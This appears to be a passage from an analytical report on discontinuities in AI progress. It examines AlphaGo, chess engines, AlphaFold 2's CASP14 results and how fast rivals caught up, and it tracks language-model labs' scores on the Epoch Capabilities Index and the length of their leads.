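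Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure and suspected that somebody had chosen them afterwards to make the result look predictable. Christiano replied that his chart dated from 2014. DeepMind's handicap games also suggest that measuring in stones and measuring in Elo give similar results here. Three free moves raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, or about 200 per move.

The later versions led Christiano to concede more. He first estimated that DeepMind's best system was about five years ahead of its nearest competition, then raised this to around ten. Measured from Crazy Stone in 2015, AlphaGo Zero made 16 years' worth of progress in two years, which put it about 14 years ahead of the trend. That exceeds the ten-year threshold AI Impacts uses for a discontinuity, which the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui did not reach. The 14-year figure may be somewhat too high, because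 ratings based on games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate the differences.

### Ratings against computing power

DeepMind's hardware tests support Brundage's view of the first AlphaGo. With one GPU instead of eight, its rating fell from 2,890 to 2,181, only 252 points above Crazy Stone. This comparison is rough because these games allowed two seconds per move instead of five and DeepMind had designed the program for several GPUs.

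A crude correction for hardware assumes that one GPU did as much useful work as 50 CPUs and that each doubling of computing power added 100 points. On those assumptions, the single-machine version had 14 times Crazy Stone's computing power, which accounts for about 380 points of its 961-point lead. The version that beat Fan Hui had about 310 times Crazy Stone's power, which accounts for up to 830 points of its 1,211-point lead. That leaves 380 to 580 points, equal to two to three years of progress at the earlier rate. The 830-point figure probably overstates the effect of hardware, because AlphaGo gained only about 54 points per doubling beyond eight GPUs.

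AlphaGo Zero is harder to explain this way. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, using a twelfth as many TPUs. Better design accounts for some of the improvement. Silver and colleagues trained alternative networks on the same data and found that two changes to the network each added about 600 Elo points.

DeepMind had also moved much of the computing from the match to the training. The strongest AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in 40 days. At 0.4 seconds per move and an assumed 200 moves per game, those games would take about 74 years to play one after another, so hundreds of machines must have been running at once. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* describes a wider trend in which the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year, mainly because researchers kept finding ways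 to use more chips together and were willing to pay for them.

Ratings can jump suddenly over time even if they rise smoothly with spending. Suppose each doubling of spending on a game adds 100 points, and spending normally doubles every two years, so programs gain 50 points a year. If a rich company then spends 64 times as much as anyone before it, the best rating rises by 600 points. That is 12 years of progress at once, but a plot of ratings against the number of doublings in spending would still be a straight line.

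For rivals, the gap in calendar time is what matters, whatever its cause. The developers of Crazy Stone and Zen could not afford DeepMind's hardware or staff, so they were years behind, and Yudkowsky's description is fair on this point. For prediction, computing power and effort matter more than calendar time. Someone who had asked in 2014 what a company like Google could do with Go would have been less surprised by AlphaGo, though AlphaGo Zero might still have surprised them.

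A jump in spending like DeepMind's would be harder to repeat across AI as a whole, because the leading companies already spend so much that none could easily multiply its total budget a hundredfold in a year. They could still move many of their chips to a neglected problem, as DeepMind later did in biology.

### Chess, where many groups had already invested

If neglect explains much of AlphaGo's jump, neural networks should have made a smaller difference in chess, where programmers had competed for decades. The top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 3,573 in 2020, an average of 54 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* highlights a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress, partly due to new test hardware.

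Chess programs that used neural networks were at first weaker than conventional ones. Giraffe, a 2015 program, was rated only 2,412, about as strong as programs from the late 1990s. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. After nine hours of training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a leading conventional program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. That score of 64 percent corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, less than two years of progress in computer chess. In 1,200 further games from set openings, AlphaZero scored 61 percent, equivalent to a lead of 78 points. The two programs ran on different kinds of chip, so even these figures do not isolate the difference between their methods.

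AlphaZero caused no jump in the public rating lists because DeepMind never released it. Neural evaluation reached the top of the Swedish list in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small network based on work by programmers of shogi (Japanese chess). The best year-end rating rose 44 points, from 3,529 to 3,573, which is slightly less than a normal year's progress.

These numbers probably understate the improvement. The best chess programs draw most of their games against each other, so even a much better one gains few points. Against the previous version, the new Stockfish reportedly won ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. Still, no program on the chess lists has had a lead close to AlphaGo's, which was about 1,000 points over its rivals.

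Chess programmers also left much of their hardware's potential unused for years. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8 would rate about 3,000 on an ordinary computer from 1997, compared with 3,400 on modern hardware. The chess champion Garry Kasparov lost that year to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, but better software could have beaten him on an ordinary computer. Programmers found those software improvements in many small steps over the next two decades, so unused hardware potential does not have to produce a sudden jump when somebody learns how to use it.

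### How soon others caught up

The Chinese company Tencent built Fine Art, a strong rival to AlphaGo that won a major computer Go tournament in Tokyo in March 2017. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, that May, and in January 2018 Fine Art beat him after giving him a two-stone handicap. Tencent was probably a year or two behind DeepMind. Nobody could measure the gap directly, because DeepMind had retired AlphaGo after the Ke Jie match without releasing it.

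Within weeks of the AlphaGo Zero paper, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, an open-source project to reproduce its results. He estimated that repeating DeepMind's training would take 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so volunteers shared the work across their own computers. A sister project for chess, Leela Chess Zero, beat Stockfish in a major championship final in 2019, less than two years after AlphaZero.

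The cost then fell quickly. In 2018 Facebook trained ELF OpenGo, which beat top professionals, on about 2,000 GPUs for roughly two weeks. The following year David Wu's KataGo passed it after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, Facebook's program would have cost about $1.3 million to train and KataGo less than $28,000.

DeepMind's rivals caught up this quickly partly because DeepMind had published detailed descriptions of AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. It lost little by doing so, since having the best Go program in the world brought it mainly publicity.

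## AlphaFold 2 and the CASP14 assessment

In 2020 DeepMind made another large jump, in predicting the shapes of proteins. About a hundred research groups were competing on this problem, and many had worked on it far longer than DeepMind. Its program, AlphaFold 2, made roughly three to seven years of progress in two years, depending on whether DeepMind's own previous entry counts as part of the earlier trend. Rivals caught up quickly, largely because DeepMind told them how the program worked.

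### A blind test every two years

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called residues, that folds into a shape which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the residues cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2021, biologists had determined the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins and knew the sequences of billions, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021).

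Since 1994 the field has measured its progress in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published, or are about to find. Entrants receive only the sequences and usually have three weeks to predict the shapes. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. According to the organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), 97 groups from 19 countries entered the fourteenth round, CASP14, in 2020.

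CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and find the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4.

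If 55 percent of residues are within 1 Å, 80 percent within 2 Å, 95 percent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 82.5. A random prediction gets about 20, and a score of 50 usually means the overall shape is right. Above about 90, the remaining differences may come from errors in the experiment as much as from errors in the prediction.

Assessors also rank the groups by the sum of their z-scores across proteins. A group's z-score on one protein is its score minus the average score of all groups, divided by the standard deviation. Unlike GDT, which measures how accurate a group's predictions are, z-scores measure its advantage over the other groups. A group could get a very high z-score without making any progress if its rivals all did equally badly.

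### From a flat decade to AlphaFold 1

Most prediction methods use related proteins from other species. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often favours a mutation in the other that restores the fit. For example, when a negatively charged residue becomes positive, its positive neighbour may become negative. Researchers stack the related sequences in a table, called an alignment, and look for columns that change together, which suggests that the residues in those columns are in contact.

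The accuracy of the best contact predictions stayed low, at about 20 percent, from 2000 to 2014, then rose quickly as researchers adopted better statistical methods and, later, neural networks.

| Round | Accuracy of best contact predictions | Structures of the hardest proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2012 | About 20% | Roughly ten years of almost no progress |
| 2014 (CASP11) | About 20% | Some progress |
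| 2016 (CASP12) | Just under 50% | Average best GDT of 52.9 |
| 2018 (CASP13) | About 70% | Average best GDT of 65.7 |
| 2020 (CASP14) | No further improvement | Trend line at a GDT of about 85 |

In 2020, the year predicted structures improved most, contact accuracy did not improve, probably because the leading groups had moved on to predicting distances. Someone who tracked only contacts would have thought the field had stalled.

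DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 and won with AlphaFold 1. The system's neural network estimated how likely each possible distance was between every pair of residues, and a separate procedure then adjusted the chain to fit those estimates. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who also competed that year, calculated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that AlphaFold 1 had improved on the previous round's best entry by about 1.8 times the usual amount. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, had improved on it by almost exactly the usual amount, which put AlphaFold 1 a little under two years ahead.

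That lead was gone by the next contest, in 2020. Other groups had clearly passed AlphaFold 1's results, even though DeepMind had not released its code. The results of public servers, which make predictions automatically for anyone who submits a sequence, had roughly matched AlphaFold 1's.

### The results in 2020

AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92.4. It scored above 90 on 58 of the 92 protein parts in DeepMind's count, according to *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). The table compares it with the best of the other groups. The TM-score is another measure of similarity, with a maximum of 1. The TM-scores in the table come from a review, *Protein Structure Prediction*. John Moult, who founded CASP, gave the scores on moderately difficult proteins in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*.

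| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of z-scores | 244.0 | 90.8 |
| Median error in the protein's backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error over all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Typical GDT on moderately difficult proteins | About 90 | About 75 |
| Average TM-score, easiest proteins | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Average TM-score, hardest proteins | 0.84 | 0.61 |

AlphaFold 2 scored about 2.7 standard deviations above the average entry on a typical protein, and the runner-up, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, scored about 1.0 above it (summed z-scores divided by 92). Other groups beat AlphaFold 2 on only four targets. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* reports that the assessors judged the 2020 set of proteins the hardest to date, so an easy set cannot explain the result.

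The improvement also made predictions useful for new purposes. One laboratory had spent about two years trying to work out the structure of a bacterial membrane protein from its X-ray data. With AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point, it succeeded within hours.

### How many years of progress

The average best score on the hardest proteins rose by 12.8 points in 2018. If that was 1.8 times the normal advance, the two previous rounds each added about 7 points. The 2020 rise was between 20 and 25 points. The lower figure is measured from the 2018 average of 65.7, and the higher one from that year's trend line for the most difficult proteins, which was a little above 60.

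| Earlier trend | Points per year | Years of progress in the 2020 step |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2018, including the flat decade | 1.7 | 12–15 |
| 2012–2016, before DeepMind entered | 3.6 | 6–7 |
| 2012–2018 | 4.5 | 4½–5½ |
| 2016–2018, AlphaFold 1's round alone | 6.4 | 3–4 |

These figures are rough because they combine two slightly different measures of the best score. They probably understate the step, since a program that already scores 85 or 90 has little room to improve.

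The 2012–2016 trend is the best one for estimating how far DeepMind had moved ahead of where the field would have been without it. Including AlphaFold 1, DeepMind's own earlier jump, makes the second jump look more ordinary. But it makes sense to include AlphaFold 1 when judging how surprised people who saw the 2018 results should have been, because those results gave them some warning.

AlQuraishi was astonished despite that warning. He recalls in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that after the 2018 contest he expected a median score between 70 and 90 by 2022, and one above 90 only in the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2 came about eight years earlier than he had forecast.

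AI Impacts subtracts the time that actually passed, so the step would count as a ten-year discontinuity only on the longest trend. That trend is a poor choice because progress had clearly sped up by 2016. AlphaFold 2 transformed its field, but it falls short of the threshold on any reasonable trend.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 1 reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs of columns before giving it to the neural network. AlphaFold 2 works with the sequences themselves and maintains two tables. The first has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The second holds the network's current estimate of how each pair of residues is related in space.

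A part of the network called the Evoformer revises both tables 48 times. It uses attention, a technique common in language models, in which the network learns which other entries to draw on when it revises each one. Unlike AlphaFold 1, it also exchanges information between the alignment and the table of pairs in each revision. Evidence about paired mutations passes from the alignment to the table of pairs, which in turn influences which parts of the alignment get the most weight.

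The Evoformer also makes use of geometry. Any three residues i, j and k form a triangle, so their distances must satisfy

d(i, j) ≤ d(i, k) + d(k, j).

AlphaFold 2's network revises its estimate for each pair of amino acids using the other two sides of the triangles that contain that pair. This makes it easier for the network to learn distances that fit together, although DeepMind did not impose that as a rule.

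A second part, the structure module, converts the tables into atom positions. It treats each residue as a rigid piece with its own position and orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves them into place over several steps. The pieces don't have to stay connected as they move, so all regions of the protein can adjust at once.

DeepMind trained the two parts together, or "end to end". Errors in the final positions led to corrections throughout the network, including the part that processes the alignment. AlphaFold 1's network learned only to predict distances, so it could not learn directly from mistakes in the finished structure.

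AlphaFold 2 then feeds its result back into the network and repeats the whole process three more times, which DeepMind calls recycling. It may find the right structure for an easy protein in the first few revisions, but may need nearly all of them for a hard one.

Finally, the network learned partly from its own predictions. DeepMind used a first version to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences and kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, taking 75 percent of the examples from these predictions and 25 percent from experiments. It hid or cropped parts of the input so that the new network could not simply reproduce the old one's predictions. This made the network considerably more accurate without any new experiments.

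### One idea or many

DeepMind tested the importance of each component by ablation, which means removing the component, retraining the network and measuring the loss of accuracy. Jumper and colleagues conclude that many different mechanisms contributed.

AlphaFold 2 worked nearly as well without some of its components. The structure module uses a form of attention that works in three dimensions, which outsiders had thought might be the crucial invention. AlQuraishi notes in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that removing it hardly changed accuracy as long as recycling remained. Removing both reduced accuracy far more. DeepMind also developed two ways of updating the triangles, and either one was enough for highly accurate structures, though the two together worked better.

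A test of AlphaFold 2's sequence databases measured this sort of overlap. Removing one large database lowered the average GDT by 0.4 points, and removing another lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, more than five times the sum of the separate losses. Removing one component at a time can therefore make each look unimportant when others can compensate for its absence.

The ablations are good evidence that no single secret explains DeepMind's lead. AlQuraishi thought the method paper contained enough new ideas for six or seven solid machine learning papers. A rival who learned only one of these ideas would probably have gained little. But because the components overlapped, a rival could leave some out or replace them and still do well.

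### Why a hundred groups missed it

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that the other entrants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but spread across many competing groups. This weakens the argument from crowded fields, because a hundred small groups may be unable to do what one large team can.

AlQuraishi blames the division partly on the contest. Academic groups kept their discoveries secret until the results came out, so they learned from one another only once every two years. Before the 2018 round, Jinbo Xu's group had worked out how to predict distances but used a simple method to build the structure. Zhang's group had a sophisticated method for building structures but still used contacts. AlQuraishi thinks the two groups together might have rivalled AlphaFold 1. DeepMind's team of about ten could share such ideas every day.

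Academic careers also reward researchers for work under their own name. DeepMind's summary of AlphaFold 2 for the contest listed 18 joint first authors, which AlQuraishi thought would be very unusual in a university. Students and postdoctoral researchers leave after a few years, and few university laboratories can afford experienced software engineers.

DeepMind's engineers found and fixed a weakness in AlphaFold 2 during the contest. One target was an enzyme with 2,180 residues, which the organisers also divided into nine smaller targets. AlphaFold 2's first predictions for these nine would have had an average GDT of only 67.4. The team found that some parts needed information from the full sequence, but that the program failed on very long chains because it had trained on short stretches. The team raised the average to 85.4 by combining predictions by hand. It then trained the network on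 longer stretches, and the improved program reached 86.5 without manual intervention. DeepMind used that version for later targets.

Computing power is a weaker explanation. Training one network took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, or 34,000 core-hours. At an assumed $1 per core-hour, one run would cost $34,000 and a dozen would cost about $400,000. A large academic laboratory could have raised that much. The many designs that DeepMind tried and rejected must have cost much more, and a small group could not have tested them as quickly. But Microsoft and Tencent also entered in 2020 and finished far behind, so money and chips were not enough to win.

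Habit may also have mattered, since most groups expected to predict contacts and then pass them to a complicated folding program. AlQuraishi built a network that predicted structures end to end before DeepMind did, and he met resistance because it skipped the usual search through possible shapes. But his network performed poorly in 2018, so other researchers had some reason to doubt the approach.

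AlQuraishi's explanation is plausible, but it comes from one competitor's experience and cannot separate the effect of organisation from that of talent. He puts the particular people on the team first.

### Yudkowsky's and Christiano's readings

Yudkowsky cites AlphaFold 2 as a case in which the parts existed but only DeepMind could combine them. The ablations and AlQuraishi's account mostly support him, although DeepMind also invented some of the parts. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky rightly adds that AlphaFold 1 was a precursor but was not good enough to replace experiments. The rise from about 60 to 90 on a 100-point scale, which may look moderate, made the predictions accurate enough for laboratories to rely on.

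Christiano suspected that AlphaFold 2 was worth little and that the field had little money. If so, his theory would allow a jump. He was right about the money, at least for drug companies. AlQuraishi complains that they had spent virtually nothing on protein structure prediction, although it mattered far more to them than to Google's parent company. If the drug companies overlooked a valuable problem, that supports Christiano's claim that neglected problems produce jumps but weakens his assumption that investors soon find valuable ones.

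The companies may instead have judged correctly that predicted structures would earn them little. AlQuaraishi did not expect AlphaFold 2 to change drug discovery much in the short term, because most of the cost comes later, in developing and testing the drugs. Christiano's theory fits this explanation better. The case is therefore poor evidence about what happens when many rich companies pursue an obviously profitable technology, but good evidence that the number of competing groups is a weak predictor of how large a jump one of them can make.

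### How rivals caught up

DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 at the CASP14 conference in late 2020, but gave much less detail than it had for the first AlphaFold. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group thought there was too little information to build anything similar. Baker's laboratory tried anyway. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) list five ideas they took from the talk, including attention, direct use of the alignment and end-to-end training. They tried many ways of combining these ideas.

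RoseTTAFold was running in a public test by mid-May 2021, less than six months after the CASP14 conference. On the CASP14 proteins, it clearly outperformed every 2020 entry its developers compared it with except AlphaFold 2. They suspected that limited computer memory might explain part of the remaining gap. RoseTTAFold's own innovation was to revise the sequence, the distances and the three-dimensional structure together instead of leaving the structure until last.

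The papers on RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 both came out on 15 July 2021. DeepMind also released its code, which made catching up much easier because other groups could start from AlphaFold 2 instead of imitating it. The most successful methods in the 2022 contest did this. "Everyone is using AlphaFold," Zhang said in Nature's *After AlphaFold*. Most of the competition had moved on to harder problems, such as how several proteins fit together.

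In May 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. They published a description of the method but at first withheld the code. The startup Chai Discovery released a comparable program, Chai-1, that September, and researchers at MIT released another, Boltz-1, in November. DeepMind made AlphaFold 3's code available for non-commercial use, also in November. Withholding the code therefore gave DeepMind a lead of only about four to six months over groups that could read the description.

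Even with shared code, a group could move ahead on one kind of problem. Many of the best entries in the 2024 contest, CASP16, again built on AlphaFold, but the most successful group on antibodies bound to their targets, led by Dima Kozakov and Sandor Vajda, relied mainly on a different approach.

### If DeepMind had kept the method secret

The gap in scores gives a rough estimate of how long AlphaFold 2's lead would have lasted. The gap was about 15 points on moderately difficult proteins. Rivals would have needed about four years to close it at the 2012–2016 rate of improvement, 3.6 points a year, or a little over two years at the faster 2018 rate. These estimates may be too low, because the last errors in a structure are usually the hardest to remove.

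Soon after the contest, AlQuraishi guessed that universities would have needed ten years to match AlphaFold 2, while a friend guessed two. After reading DeepMind's paper, AlQuraishi settled on at least five or six years. He based this estimate on how many separate ideas others would have had to discover, so it does not depend on the scores. Together, the two methods suggest that the lead would have lasted roughly two to six years.

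RoseTTAFold closed much of that gap within months, which suggests that the conference talk helped rivals a great deal. They learned from it which ideas to try, and the results had already shown them that high accuracy was possible. To protect its lead, DeepMind would probably have had to skip the talk, and perhaps the contest too.

Outsiders might then have overlooked DeepMind's lead even if they had seen some of its results. Earlier in 2020, the CASP community had pooled predictions for ten proteins of the virus that causes Covid-19, including some from an earlier version of AlphaFold 2. When experimenters later solved two of the structures, DeepMind's predictions were by far the most accurate. But only one of the many methods that researchers had used to pick the best prediction had chosen DeepMind's, and for only one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that some methods failed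 because they favoured predictions that resembled the others, and DeepMind's were so much more accurate that they looked different.

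## Each lab's path within the language-model frontier

About a hundred research groups were predicting protein structures, but they had little commercial funding. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have attracted several of the world's richest companies, so they are a better test of whether competition keeps developers close together. Since late 2024, the best public model's score on a broad index of ability has risen by about 14 points a year, more than twice as fast as before. The trend has been fairly steady, but it includes a sudden speed-up at OpenAI in September 2024 and a separate one at Anthropic about a year later. Rivals have usually matched the best model within one to seven months.

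### What a point on the index means

A single benchmark is of little use for tracking several years of progress, because weak models all score close to zero on it and strong ones close to 100 percent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, therefore combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams.

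As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they were tested on.

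The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. According to Epoch, when the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling, a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to a time horizon that grows about sevenfold each year, and a gain of 6 points to one that grows about 2.3-fold.

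The scores are too uncertain to show which lab is ahead when the gap is small. A leading model's 90 percent interval is typically 3 to 6 points wide, and old scores shift whenever Epoch AI adds new results. An earlier Epoch table had Google's Gemini 3 Pro ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 2 points, but a table from September 2026 has GPT-5.2 ahead by a quarter of a point. Google DeepMind, one of the labs being compared, paid for the research paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of DeepMind's safety researchers helped write it. Epoch has full rights over the index, according to its *Overview*.

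### The change of pace in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train such models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch fits one straight line to the ten non-reasoning models that set records between March 2023 and February 2025, and another to the thirteen reasoning models that did so between September 2024 and June 2026. The line for non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models rises by 14.

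Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record for the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2. It then checked how well each curve predicted later models, mainly over the next six months. On the first three measures, a pair of separate lines predicted best, with reasoning models showing both a one-off jump and a pace two to three times faster. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a sharp break.

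WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest, so progress on other work may have sped up less.

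The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated it to April 2024 using the ECI, five months before o1-preview, and to October 2024 using METR's time horizon. The analysis fitted a single breakpoint, and Epoch acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous.

### Two speed-ups a year apart

In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI sped up, overtook the other labs and stayed ahead long enough that its trend nearly matched the frontier trend. Anthropic did not speed up until late 2025. On this account, each lab roughly doubled its pace once, and the frontier's pace did not double twice.

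Epoch's September 2026 table makes it possible to check this. The paces below are how much each lab's best score changed between the start and end of each period, in points per year.

| Lab | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.0 (March 2023 to August 2024) | 15.6 (September 2024 to April 2026) |
| Anthropic | 12.3 (July 2023 to September 2025) | 22.4 (September 2025 to June 2026) |
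| Google | 13.0 (May 2023 to December 2024) | 13.1 (December 2024 to August 2026) |

The timing fits nostalgebraist's account well, but the doubling is less certain. OpenAI's earlier pace looks very slow because the period begins with GPT-4, which was far ahead of its time. Starting instead with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, using Epoch's older table, gives a pace of 4.3 points a year, and starting with InstructGPT two months earlier gives 9.7. OpenAI's speed-up could therefore range from less than twofold to more than sevenfold.

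Anthropic's pace rose by a factor of 1.8, but much of the increase comes from one model, Claude Fable 5, which scored almost 5 points more than the model Anthropic had released twelve days earlier. Without it, Anthropic's pace from September 2025 to May 2026 was 16 points a year, only a third faster than before. Later results make a lasting speed-up more likely. A reader commenting on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) gives Epoch's score for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, as 173. That would put Anthropic's pace since September 2025 at about 23 points a year.

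nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from large-scale reasoning training that reached it later than OpenAI, while others credit AI help with research. Anthropic had in fact released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. That model raised its best score by 7.5 points in four months, but over the next seven months Anthropic advanced at only 8.6 points a year. If reasoning training explains the later speed-up, the explanation must be its scale, since Anthropic already had the basic method.

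Google's average pace hardly changed, although its early scores are very uncertain. It advanced in large jumps separated by slow periods. For example, its best score rose by more than 8 points in ten weeks in early 2025, but by only 2.5 points between February and August 2026.

### How the frontier stayed steady

The next table gives the best ECI score each lab had reached by each of six dates. The last column is the leader's margin over the second-highest of the three labs.

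| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2024 | 129.1 | 130.0 | 127.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 January 2025 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 135.2 | 7.5 |
| 1 September 2025 | 150.0 | 144.4 | 145.8 | 4.2 |
| 1 January 2026 | 155.1 | 150.0 | 153.1 | 2.0 |
| 1 May 2026 | 161.7 | 155.9 | 154.6 | 5.8 |
| 1 September 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 157.1 | 0.8 |

OpenAI's speed-up shows clearly in the frontier because OpenAI was almost level with the leader when the speed-up began. o1-mini scored 7.6 points above OpenAI's previous best model and raised the overall record by 6.6 points.

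Anthropic was further behind when its progress sped up. Its best score rose by 15.6 points between September 2025 and June 2026, but only the last 0.8 points raised the frontier.

Catching up also explains why the frontier rose so slowly before reasoning models. Anthropic and Google were each improving by 12 or 13 points a year, twice the frontier's pace, but much of that progress only brought them up to GPT-4's level.

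### How reasoning models spread

Reasoning models are a well-dated example of a new method passing from one lab to others.

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain on the lab's previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 7.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21 January 2025 | 136.2 | 1.0 |
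| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 8.4 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, was the first other developer to pass OpenAI's o1-mini, 130 days after its release. It built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which it had released less than four weeks earlier, so nearly all of R1's 6.6-point gain came from the new kind of training. The gain was equal to about a year of progress at the frontier's old pace. R1 was 3 points behind the full o1, which OpenAI had released the month before.

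When o1 came out, OpenAI led the best model from any other lab by 7.5 points. Closing that gap would have taken 14 months at the frontier's old pace and more than six months at its new pace. Google closed it in three and a half months, because a lab that adopts a new method makes a jump of its own. Similarly, other researchers came close to AlphaFold 2 much sooner than one would have expected from the gap in scores. Dividing a leader's margin by the usual rate of progress can badly overestimate how long the lead will last if rivals can learn the method behind it.

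OpenAI had not published how it trained o1, but the model showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek then described how it had trained R1 and released the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, so anyone with enough computers could run or modify it. This probably helped the labs that followed, though Google and Anthropic released reasoning models too soon afterwards to have started from R1.

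These intervals are between public releases, so the real lag in developing the method could have been longer or shorter.

### Who led, and for how long

First place changed hands nine times between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI still held it for 1,020 of those 1,183 days, or 86 percent. Google led twice, for 16 days and 23 days. Some of these changes may not have been real. Claude 3 Opus, for example, passed GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

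The time lag is a better measure of how far ahead a leader was. The table below shows how long it took for another lab to release a model that scored at least as high, and for anyone to release an open-weight model that did.

| Leading model | First match by another lab | First open-weight match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus, 11.6 months | Llama 3.1-405B, 16.3 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | o1-mini, 2.8 months | Phi-4, 5.7 months |
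| o1 (December 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.4 months | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 7.2 months |
| o3 (April 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro, 7.1 months | Kimi K2.5, 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro, 3.4 months | GLM-5.1, 8.0 months |

No model since GPT-4 has matched its lead of almost a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, led for less than seven weeks. However, the measured length of a lead can depend on tiny differences in score. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after less than three months, and counting that as a match would cut o3's lead by more than half.

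Open-weight models have trailed the frontier by roughly six to nine months since 2024. Epoch has some evidence that their developers tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, so their true lag may be longer.

Shorter lags do not necessarily mean smaller gaps in capability, because the frontier now moves faster. A 4-point gap meant a lag of eight months at the old pace but means one of only a little over three months at the new pace.

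### Claude Mythos Preview

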